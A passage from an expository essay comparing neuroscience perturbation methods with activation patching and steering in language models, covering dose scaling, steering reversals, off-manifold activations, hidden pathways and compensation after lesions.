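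The result concerns models, and *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examined the conclusion that real circuits vary as widely as the models do. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later modelling study by Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), supports the narrower point that a circuit may tolerate one kind of change better than another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder also criticise the habit of averaging across animals, because it treats differences between animals as experimental noise when they may be a basic property of nervous systems.

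These hidden differences matter once someone intervenes. Morozova, Newstein and Marder (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, built circuits from pairs of living crab neurons that are silent when isolated. Simulated synapses made each neuron inhibit the other above a threshold voltage, and a simulated "H current" pushed each neuron's voltage up after it had fallen. The pairs then took turns to fire. Depending on the threshold, they did so by one of two mechanisms:

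- *Escape.* The inhibited neuron climbs above the threshold and shuts down its partner.
- *Release.* The active neuron falls below the threshold and frees its partner.

Increasing the H conductance sped up the rhythm in escape circuits, because the inhibited neuron's voltage rose sooner. In release circuits, it prolonged the active neuron's burst and slowed the rhythm. Warming the preparation from 10 to 20 °C, with the simulated currents kept the same, stopped the rhythm in 9 of 15 release circuits but hardly affected escape circuits. Before these perturbations, the two kinds of circuit had statistically similar rhythms at some settings, although neurons in escape circuits were active for a smaller part of each cycle. Morozova and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to identify the mechanism from ordinary spiking without perturbing the circuit.

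If a language model uses different internal computations to reach the same answer on two prompts, the same patch could help on one and hurt on the other, so similar outputs are a poor reason to pool prompts. Electrophysiologists can rarely find out why two cells responded differently, but a network researcher can go back to the exact prompts and trace where the runs diverged.

### Fitting the dose to the cell

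One way to handle variation between cells is to use the same settings for all of them, as Chance and colleagues did to show that the effect did not need fine tuning. In some cells, the curve shifted sideways as well as flattening. They could have removed the shift by adjusting the balance of excitation and inhibition for each cell, but chose not to, which makes their result in 15 out of 18 cells more convincing.

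However, the effect of an added conductance depends on its ratio to the cell's own conductance, so the same number of nanosiemens can affect two cells differently. By the passive-cell formula, adding 10 nanosiemens moves the voltage of a cell with a leak of 10 nanosiemens halfway to the reversal potential, but moves that of a cell with a leak of 2.5 nanosiemens four-fifths of the way. Moving the second cell halfway takes only 2.5 nanosiemens.

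*Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* describes an experiment on retinal cells whose resistance had a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. Applying the same conductances to every cell would have overwhelmed some and barely affected others. For each cell, the experimenters multiplied the excitatory and inhibitory conductances by a common factor, chosen so that the voltage changes were similar to those that visual stimuli evoke. This preserved the ratio between excitation and inhibition, which was the subject of the experiment.

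Scaling can still influence the result indirectly, because a neuron does not spike until its voltage is high enough. The study measured direction selectivity partly with an index:

(preferred − opposite) / (preferred + opposite)

Here the two quantities are the cell's responses to motion in its preferred direction and in the opposite one. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes for the preferred direction and none for the other, so its index is 1. If a larger common factor raised the counts to 16 and 4, the index would fall to 0.6 even though the ratio of excitation to inhibition had not changed. By matching the dose to natural voltage changes, experimenters have a reason for their choice of factor that does not depend on the index.

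### The risk of tuning towards the answer

Danielewicz, Girier and colleagues (2026), in *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, fitted the dose in a riskier way. They added simulated sodium and potassium channels to granule cells, a type of neuron in the mouse hippocampal formation. They tried different settings in each cell, aiming for a similar and optimal response, which they judged by the number of spikes during small current steps of 40 to 80 picoamperes. They settled on a sodium conductance of 50 nanosiemens in 10 of the 17 cells, 100 in four, 10 in two and 200 in one, a twentyfold range. The mix of potassium channels also varied.

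Danielewicz and colleagues report that the extra channels significantly changed the firing rate of cells that normally fired slowly, but not of cells that fired fast. Firing rate is a count of spikes over time, so they chose the dose with much the same measure that they used for the result. The tuning does not fully determine the result, because they tested currents up to 1,200 picoamperes, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference between slow and fast cells comes from the channels and how much from the choice of settings. When they added a simple leak in the same study, they plotted the added conductance as a multiple of the cell's own, which avoids the problem.

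Tuning can make an intervention appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a channel has no effect on a cell's firing, and the cell's spike count varies randomly between trials with a standard deviation of 2. An experimenter who tries four settings once each and keeps the one with the most spikes will, on average, record about 2 spikes more than the cell's true mean. New trials at the chosen setting would reveal the mistake, because the count would return, on average, to the true mean.

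Fitting the dose to a response is legitimate if the experimenter then measures something else. The heart researchers did this when they matched three currents by resting voltage and then compared action potentials. *Multifactorial approach is needed to unravel the maturation phases of human neurons* describes a similar method for neurons grown from stem cells. The experimenters set the simulated synapses so that a slow, 4-hertz input evoked about 10 spikes per sweep. Because they fixed that count, they can't use it to test whether older neurons fire more than younger ones, but they could still compare the conductance needed to reach it or the response to a faster, 20-hertz input.

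In steering, the equivalent of the twentyfold range is the strength α. An α of 4 can be a small or a large change, because activations vary in size between models, layers and directions. Strengths are easier to compare when measured in standard deviations of the projection over ordinary prompts. If the standard deviation is 2, adding 4 moves the activation by two standard deviations; if it is 0.5, adding 4 moves it by eight, possibly into a state that the model never reaches by itself. Tuning is riskier than in a cell, because a researcher can test hundreds of settings in an afternoon. If 20 combinations of layer and strength work equally well and their measurement errors are independent, the best-looking one will on average appear almost 1.9 standard errors better than it is.

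### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering results on language models vary widely even at a fixed strength. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that reliability depended heavily on the target behaviour, and that steering had no effect on some behaviours. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude, and computed a steering vector for each set by Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages the differences between paired examples. On new questions, they measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, with and without steering.

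Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst.

A short approximation explains how an average improvement can include so many reversals. If m is the logit difference, x the activation on a particular prompt and s the steering vector, then adding a small multiple λ of s changes m by about

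Δm ≈ λ × (s · ∇m(x))

where ∇m(x), the gradient, is the direction in which moving the activation would raise m fastest on that prompt. The effect is positive when s lies within 90 degrees of the gradient and negative when it lies further away. The vector is the same for every prompt, but the gradient is not. This is the counterpart of the slope in the cortical neurons, with the difference that the background made their slope smaller and never turned it negative.

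The 50 per cent figure is the share of prompts on which the logit difference fell, however slightly and whether or not the model's answer changed. A vector that only caused tiny random shifts would also score 50 per cent, as would one that strongly helped half the prompts and strongly harmed the rest. A histogram of the changes would distinguish these two cases, but the average and the percentage might not.

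Braun and colleagues found two signs in the training examples that predict how well a vector will work. In the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Examples with and without the behaviour also formed two tight groups for the easy behaviours when their activations were projected onto the steering direction, but overlapped for the difficult ones. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between a constant vector and behaviours that a single straight direction does not represent well. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a correlation across 36 behaviours.

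Both studies used multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the one-third figure may not apply to current models or to free text. Checking for reversals is still worthwhile, because even in a larger model the gradients for different prompts need not all align with one vector.

### Choosing the pairs of prompts

In activation patching, choosing the context includes choosing which two prompts to compare. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts differ in the landmark. If the researcher instead compares "The Colosseum is in" with "The Colosseum is made of", the landmark stays the same and the question changes. A part that stores information about the Colosseum may then seem unimportant, because its activation is similar in both runs. Both comparisons are valid, but each result applies only to the difference between the two prompts used.

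Selecting which prompts or cells to study can narrow the result further. Researchers may keep only prompt pairs that the model answers correctly, since otherwise there is no right answer to restore. The retinal experimenters similarly recorded only from cells with large sodium currents. Such rules are sensible, but the findings then describe only the prompts or cells that passed, and researchers should report how many they excluded.

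Scoring can also mislead, though this is a smaller problem. The usual score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that a patch recovers. A change of 1 logit is 12.5 per cent of a gap of 8 logits but 200 per cent of a gap of 0.5, so a pair with a small gap can dominate an average over many pairs. Researchers can avoid this by setting a minimum gap in advance or by also reporting the change in logits.

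The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Braun and colleagues built their contrasting examples in seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The resulting vectors for one behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86. No format clearly worked best, and the results depended much more on the choice of behaviour. But they always tested on the same plain format, so this does not show that a vector keeps working when the test format changes. Braun and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues found that vectors often failed to transfer when the prompts changed.

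A contrast should also include the behaviour in the form the researcher cares about. Whether a model writes in verse or prose is spread over a whole response and may be hard to see in one next-token prediction. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, therefore use contrasting inputs with long responses, measure how much each component contributes to the difference, and steer those that contribute most. They tested refusal, flattery of the user and writing style in three models. Their method did better than probes at choosing a small set of attention heads to steer. Probes detect where information is present but don't test whether it affects the output.

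### Steering only under some conditions

If a vector helps on some prompts and harms others, a researcher can apply it selectively. Conditional steering measures the activation before changing it and adds the vector only if a test is met. In its simplest form,

x′ = x + αv if c·x > θ, and x′ = x otherwise

where v is the steering vector, c a direction that identifies the relevant kind of prompt and θ a threshold. A developer might use a direction for medical questions as c, for example, and one for cautious answers as v. The threshold methods for honesty and for keeping chatbots in character, described earlier, are a special case in which c and v lie along the same line.

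A condition on when to steer can reduce the number of prompts that steering makes worse without changing the average effect, so comparing only averages can hide its benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that steering improves 70 prompts out of 100 by 2 points each and worsens the other 30 by 1 point each, for an average change of +1.1. If a condition restricts steering to 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, the lost benefits and the avoided harms cancel out. The average over all 100 prompts is still +1.1, but the number of prompts that steering makes worse drops from 30 to 10.

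The test has to pick out the right prompts, which the boundary for honesty in Llama failed to do. The two signs that Braun and colleagues found do not directly provide a better test, because they indicate whether a behaviour is suitable for steering but not which prompts will respond badly. A researcher could estimate the gradient for each prompt and skip those where it opposes the vector, but this takes more computation and works only if the researcher can score the outcome.

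A condition also changes what the experiment tests. If a researcher chooses a condition because the vector works well on the prompts that meet it, the result shows that the vector is useful on those prompts, but it is weak evidence that the vector represents the behaviour in general.

### A procedure

The neuroscience practice and the steering results together suggest the following steps for an experiment on a language model.

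1. *Sample the contexts.* Decide which situations the conclusion should cover, such as short questions, long conversations and prompts with standing instructions, and draw prompts from each. For patching, include several kinds of contrast. Record which prompts or pairs were excluded and why.
2. *Scale the dose.* Express the strength in units of the natural spread at that layer, and test several strengths. Report the raw size as well, so that others can repeat the experiment.
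3. *Fix the dose on separate data.* Use one set of prompts to choose the layer, strength and any condition, then leave them unchanged for the final test. Keep prompts made from the same template in the same set, or the test will contain near copies of the prompts used for tuning. If the dose has to vary between contexts, set it by a rule that does not use the outcome.
4. *Report the distribution as well as the mean.* Compare each prompt with itself, with and without the intervention, and plot the changes separately for each context. State how many prompts moved in the wrong direction by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The retinal experimenters repeated each combination of conductances at least eight times per cell because a cell's response varies. A network's logits on a fixed prompt are essentially repeatable, so a clear reversal there is a real effect on that prompt. Generated text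 does vary when the model samples its words at random, and needs several samples per prompt.

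## Keeping the altered state within the natural range

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the system never uses by itself. In the heart-cell simulations, for example, the constant current pushed the voltage between beats to levels at which a cell's behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally beats. Unnatural states are harder to spot in a language model, because an activation has thousands of entries, and each can have an ordinary value even if the combination never occurs naturally.

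### Natural patterns of brain activity

The natural range is the set of internal states that a system reaches without intervention. Neuroscientists often call it the intrinsic manifold. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes it using a space with one axis per neuron, where each point represents the activity of all the neurons at one moment. Because neurons share inputs and influence one another, the points recorded during a task fill only a small part of this space. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another point in that part, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it outside.

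Jazayeri and Afraz compare the brain to a clock. Moving a clock's atoms at random would reveal little about how it works, but turning a whole cogwheel, with its atoms in their usual relative positions, would show what the wheel drives. Turning one wheel necessarily breaks its normal relation to the others, because the experiment tests that wheel's effect independently of the rest. An on-manifold perturbation is therefore natural only for the neurons under study. Similarly, patching the whole output of an MLP places an output that is natural in itself among activations from a different prompt.

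The distinction matters most when an intervention has no effect. If an on-manifold perturbation leaves behaviour unchanged, the neurons either don't drive the behaviour or drive it only together with other neurons. If an off-manifold perturbation leaves behaviour unchanged, it could also be that the stimulus never produced the pattern the brain uses. Jazayeri and Afraz rank these off-manifold failures among the least informative null results.

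Successful interventions can still be useful when they push neural activity outside its natural range. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes, a sign of unnatural activity, yet strong enough stimulation triggers a reflexive shift of gaze. That reflex evidently doesn't need the details of the natural pattern that stimulation fails to reproduce. Stimulating individual colour-sensitive cells in the human retina had stranger results, including colours the volunteers had never seen. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that if research on colour vision had begun with such experiments, it might have missed that colour vision depends on three types of cell.

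Current stimulation tools often push neural activity outside its natural range. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, experimenters stimulated about a cubic millimetre of a monkey's visual cortex and found images that matched the effect on its perception. An algorithm scored only 3 of 20 of these images as natural. This evidence is indirect because the algorithm scored the images, not the neural activity. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation within the manifold of natural activity as an emerging challenge.

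The timing of neural activity can be unnatural too. Cooling a region of a songbird's brain slowed its song without otherwise changing it much. Each momentary pattern of activity was normal, but the patterns followed one another too slowly. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests a separate distinction for such cases, between "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics" perturbations.

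### Patterns that monkeys could and could not learn

The natural range might reflect only habit, in which case an animal could leave it for a reward. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues tested this with a closed-loop brain-computer interface in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). Two rhesus monkeys watched a cursor on a screen as they moved it to targets by changing the activity of 85 to 91 recorded units in the motor cortex.

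Each day, the experimenters identified ten factors, which are patterns in which the units tended to rise and fall together. A decoder first converted the units' activity into these factors and then converted the factors into cursor velocity. Once a monkey was moving the cursor well, the experimenters changed the decoder in one of two ways:

- *Within the manifold.* They shuffled the links between factors and cursor movement. The monkey could succeed with its usual patterns, but had to use them for different movements.
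- *Outside the manifold.* They shuffled the links between units and factors. To succeed, the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity.

One monkey had 600 trials to learn each new decoder and the other had 400. They generally regained good control in the 42 within-manifold sessions but not in the 54 outside-manifold sessions. When the original decoder returned after within-manifold sessions, performance dropped briefly, as expected if the monkeys had learned. This after-effect was significantly larger than in the outside-manifold sessions for one monkey, and the other showed a similar but non-significant trend.

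Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for initial difficulty, for the angle between old and new decoders, and for how much single units would have to change. For one monkey they also equalised the number of possible shuffles, at 3,628,800. These controls make it unlikely that the outside-manifold decoders were harder for some other reason. The monkeys still learned a few of the outside-manifold decoders. Ten factors may have been too few to capture the whole natural range, and several days of practice might have helped.

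The experimenters changed the decoder, not the neurons, so the result shows how hard it is for a brain to produce unnatural patterns within a few hours. A network researcher doesn't face this difficulty, because a model will compute an output from any activation written into it.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that even patching with natural values can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Copying the first entry of the natural state (r, 0) into the natural state (0, r) gives (r, r). Each entry still has a natural value, but the new state lies √2 × r from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than any natural state.

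The proof extends to almost any shape. If swapping entries between natural states never leaves the natural range, the range must contain every combination of the values its entries take. This is because we can reach any such combination by starting from a natural state and copying in the values one at a time, and every step stays inside the range. A convex range with this property must be a box aligned with the axes. For any other convex shape, some swaps lead outside, though many may still be safe.

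A small example from Grant and colleagues shows why this matters. A model decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal in natural states and so cancel out. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The patch has flipped the decision as if h₂ carried it, though the model normally decides by h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

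They also measured three common methods in language models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between two groups' average activations, much as steering does.
- *Sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild an activation from a set of learned features, produce an approximation that can then replace the original.
- *Boundless Distributed Alignment Search* (Boundless DAS) trains a program to find directions in which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

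For each of the three methods, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. All three distances were larger than the distance between natural samples. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts tends to keep a model closer to its usual states than ablation does. Patching can also be more extreme, as in experiments cited by Grant and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

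### A decision flipped through a silent unit

Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the model's computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v from the null space of W (where Wv = 0) leaves the layer's output unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. A change outside the null space can also be harmless, for example if a patch changes a quantity's size but not its sign, and later layers use only the sign.

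The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are units, directions or circuits that stay inactive on natural inputs and become active under an intervention. Grant and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes an activation with four entries and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the three units. The network outputs "class A" if the score is above zero and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states.

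The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Their difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this to each class-B state.

| State | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
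| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both patched states as class A, but B1's classification changes entirely because of u₃, which is inactive in all four natural states. Someone who saw only the classifications would wrongly conclude that the patch had activated the network's usual mechanism for recognising class A.

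B2 crosses over through u₁, which A1 also uses, but its route is not quite natural either. Half of B2's fourth entry remains and contributes 0.25 to u₁, which would otherwise be zero. In genuine class-A states, the fourth entry is always zero.

### The trouble with averages

Grant and colleagues propose projecting a patched state onto the convex hull of the natural states, meaning the nearest point that is a weighted average of them. In this network, the hull for class A is the line between A1 and A2, and both patched states project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The three units are then

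u₁ = ReLU(0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5) = 0

u₂ = ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0

u₃ = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0

so the score is zero and the answer returns to class B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the patch worked only by leaving the natural range. The calculation does not support that, because the midpoint of two genuine class-A states is itself not recognised as class A. Moving A1 or A2 there would destroy the correct answer as well. Every other point on the line scores above zero, so the projection happens to land on the only point that fails.

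The convex hull of natural activations can contain states that the network never enters. Ablation with an average value has the same problem, since the average of natural activations may not be natural. An activation recorded from a real class-A input is a safer replacement.

Grant and colleagues also try to prevent divergence during training. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the relevant variables already have the values the patch is meant to produce. The average of these is a target t, and training penalises a patched activation p by

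½‖p − t‖² − ½cos(p, t)

which is smallest when p matches t in both position and direction. In Boundless DAS on a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

A modified version of the penalty, which applies only to the directions that matter for the task, was tested on artificial data with ten classes defined by two features, plus 16 entries of noise. Training DAS on behaviour alone gave a divergence of 0.032 along the two features and an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. Training it on the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. The penalty also helped when DAS was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The runs also differed in their training method, so this correlation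 doesn't establish that lower divergence caused the improvement.

The penalty has a weakness similar to the projection's, because its target is an average. In the artificial data, each class forms one compact cluster, so the average lies among natural states. But for class A in the ReLU network, the target would be the midpoint that scores zero. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

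### Changes that appear only in another context

A patch can pass every test in one context and misbehave in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and demonstrate it by extending the ReLU network with a context signal v and a third answer, C. The network now picks the highest of three scores, with ties between A and B going to A:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + v − 1

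For the patched B1 state, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The answer is A, as intended, until v exceeds 0.75, when it becomes C. In natural states u₃ is zero, and C can win only when v exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues use a lower limit of 1 for the natural case.) With v at 0.9, the patch produces an answer that no natural state of either class would give. The experimenter won't see this if all the test prompts have v below 0.75.

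This is a stronger reason to vary the context than the differences in slope discussed earlier, because the patch sets up a new pathway that the context then completes. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend both testing for sensitivity to context and reporting divergence outside the null space.

### The dispute over patching along a direction

Researchers had already argued over hidden pathways in patching that overwrites only an activation's projection along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can appear to carry information when the model does not use it that way. The misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

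Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the number. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two entries, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The difference in the disconnected entry has activated the dormant one, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third entry would produce the same output, but here the third entry has not changed.

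Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a pen to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that the MLP in layer 8 does not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this information in that MLP, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that lies in the null space of the relevant weights, and patched again. In the table, removing 100 per cent of the logit difference would make the two names equally likely.

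| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Consistent with this, replacing all of the MLP layer's activations slightly strengthens the original answer, but replacing only one direction removes almost half of the difference between the names.

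Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as examples of how networks distribute information, because there is no reason to expect natural activations to stay out of the null space of later weights. They also argue that the test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the third entry alone is a correct direction, but by their calculation removing its null-space part leaves only 20 per cent of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

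That figure depends on how the remaining part is scaled. This part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than one unit, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. Rescaling it to length one makes the patched output 5, and the correct direction then passes the test, although they expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion worse. The misleading direction passes too, because this network's output is a single number and both directions reduce to the same effective part. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers.

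Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a patch can remove half of a logit difference without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently removes about half the difference is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The differences here were also much larger than in Wu and colleagues' example. They averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7 per cent of that leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1.

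Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only have learned to produce one particular answer. The criticism is sound, and the remedy is again to test on separate data.

The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues' own experiments found 70 per cent accuracy for the residual stream and 4 per cent for the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about name position. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the copying network are artificial, because rotating its hidden state would turn the misleading direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

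Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later recast the problem in terms of the natural range. A dormant direction hardly varies on natural inputs, so a patch that changes it substantially produces an unnatural state by definition. This avoids the argument over labels and gives researchers something to measure. Grant and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear method can match almost any proposed algorithm to a network. A successful match would then be weak evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

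### Divergence matters relative to a claim

An unnatural state is a problem when the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about the unaltered model. If adding a vector makes the model refuse, that result holds for the altered model even if its activations are unnatural. But it doesn't establish that the model normally refuses by moving along that direction, because the added vector could be acting through a hidden pathway.

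Grant and colleagues explain that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the purpose of the experiment. A change in the null space of a layer's weights is harmless to claims about the layer's output, but it can mislead someone studying the contribution of each weight. An experimenter may also make such a change deliberately, to check that it has no effect.

The argument is right, but it justifies practical steering less than it might seem to. A developer who only wants better behaviour can ignore which pathway produces it, but can't ignore dormant changes, because users will supply contexts that the tests didn't cover.

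### Checks on an altered state

Checking each entry of an activation separately misses unnatural combinations. Suppose two entries each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The entries of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are all one standard deviation from the mean, but after accounting for the correlation, the first state is about 1.0 standard deviations away and the second about 4.5. This correlation-adjusted distance can still fail when natural states form separate clusters, as in the ReLU network, where the faulty midpoint is the class average. Researchers can also measure the distance from the altered state to the nearest recorded activation and compare it with the same distance for natural activations left out of the reference set. A patch that copies in a whole natural activation will pass these checks at the patched layer, so later layers need checking too.

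To find newly active units, the researcher records each unit's range on natural inputs, then lists the units that fall outside that range after the intervention. Repeating the intervention with those units held at their unpatched values shows whether the effect depends on them. In the ReLU network, holding u₃ at zero returns the patched B1 state to class B but leaves B2 in class A, so the check would miss B2's partly unnatural route. The check can also wrongly flag units whose values are natural but rare, so the natural sample has to be large.

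If many random vectors of the same length change the behaviour as much as the chosen one, the effect probably comes from the vector's length rather than its direction. If the chosen vector were no different from the random ones, it would have a larger effect than all of 99 random vectors only one time in a hundred. Random vectors are a weak comparison, however, because most of their length lies outside the natural range. If natural variation occupied 100 of 5,120 dimensions, only about 14 per cent of a typical random vector's length would lie within them. Differences between randomly chosen natural activations, rescaled to the same length, provide a harder test. Neither control rules out a hidden pathway, because the misleading direction in the copying network would also have a larger effect than most random directions.

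*Graded doses.* Applying the intervention at several strengths can reveal where a new pathway opens. Adding only a fraction of the mean difference to the two class-B states in the ReLU network gives these scores:

| Fraction of the patch | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B2's score rises steadily from the start. B1's stays at zero until the patch reaches two-thirds of its full strength, when u₃ switches on and makes the score climb six times as steeply as B2's. A sudden bend like this is a reason to inspect the units that became active there, though ordinary mechanisms can have thresholds too. If the behaviour changes only at patch strengths that push the activation far outside its natural range, the experiment supports a claim about what the model can be made to do, but not about how it normally works.

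## Allowing for compensation by the rest of the system

Removing one part of a system can mislead an experimenter in two ways. The part may look unnecessary because other parts make up for its loss, which neuroscientists call compensation and language model researchers call self-repair. Or it may look necessary because its loss disrupts other parts that could have done the job without it.

### When other parts cover for a loss

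In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe a well-studied case in monkeys. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, can each trigger saccades, the eyes' rapid jumps from one point to another. Both areas connect directly to the brainstem circuits that control eye movements. Permanent damage to either area alone causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. Someone who destroyed only the frontal eye field and waited a few weeks before testing could easily conclude that saccades do not depend on it.

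The two areas are also not immediately interchangeable. In another experiment, researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the second pathway worked independently, the stimulation should still have moved the eyes normally, but it produced saccades in only about half of cases, and their landing points were abnormally variable. Bell and Bultitude think the surviving area can take over, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise.

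Other systems also withstand one loss better than two. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) describe an experiment on locating sounds in which silencing the primary auditory cortex produced the full deficit usually attributed to it only when the experimenters also silenced a neighbouring area. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing either of two forelimb areas in mice disrupted performance less than silencing both. That could mean the two areas do the same job, or that other areas responded quickly. In *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions*, Coleman and Vu found that zebra finches recovered their song after losing a nucleus called Uvaeformis on one side of the brain, but not after losing it on both sides. Even the birds that recovered sometimes ordered their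 syllables slightly differently.

A joint lesion can mislead too, by making it look as if two structures compensate for each other when they don't. Bell and Bultitude recount an experiment in which monkeys had only mild trouble recognising objects after losing the amygdala or the hippocampus, but serious trouble after losing both. The surgeons had removed the structures by suction, which also damaged nearby cortex. Damage to that cortex alone caused similar trouble, while a toxin that destroyed both structures and spared the cortex caused none.

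### When removal disturbs the parts that remain

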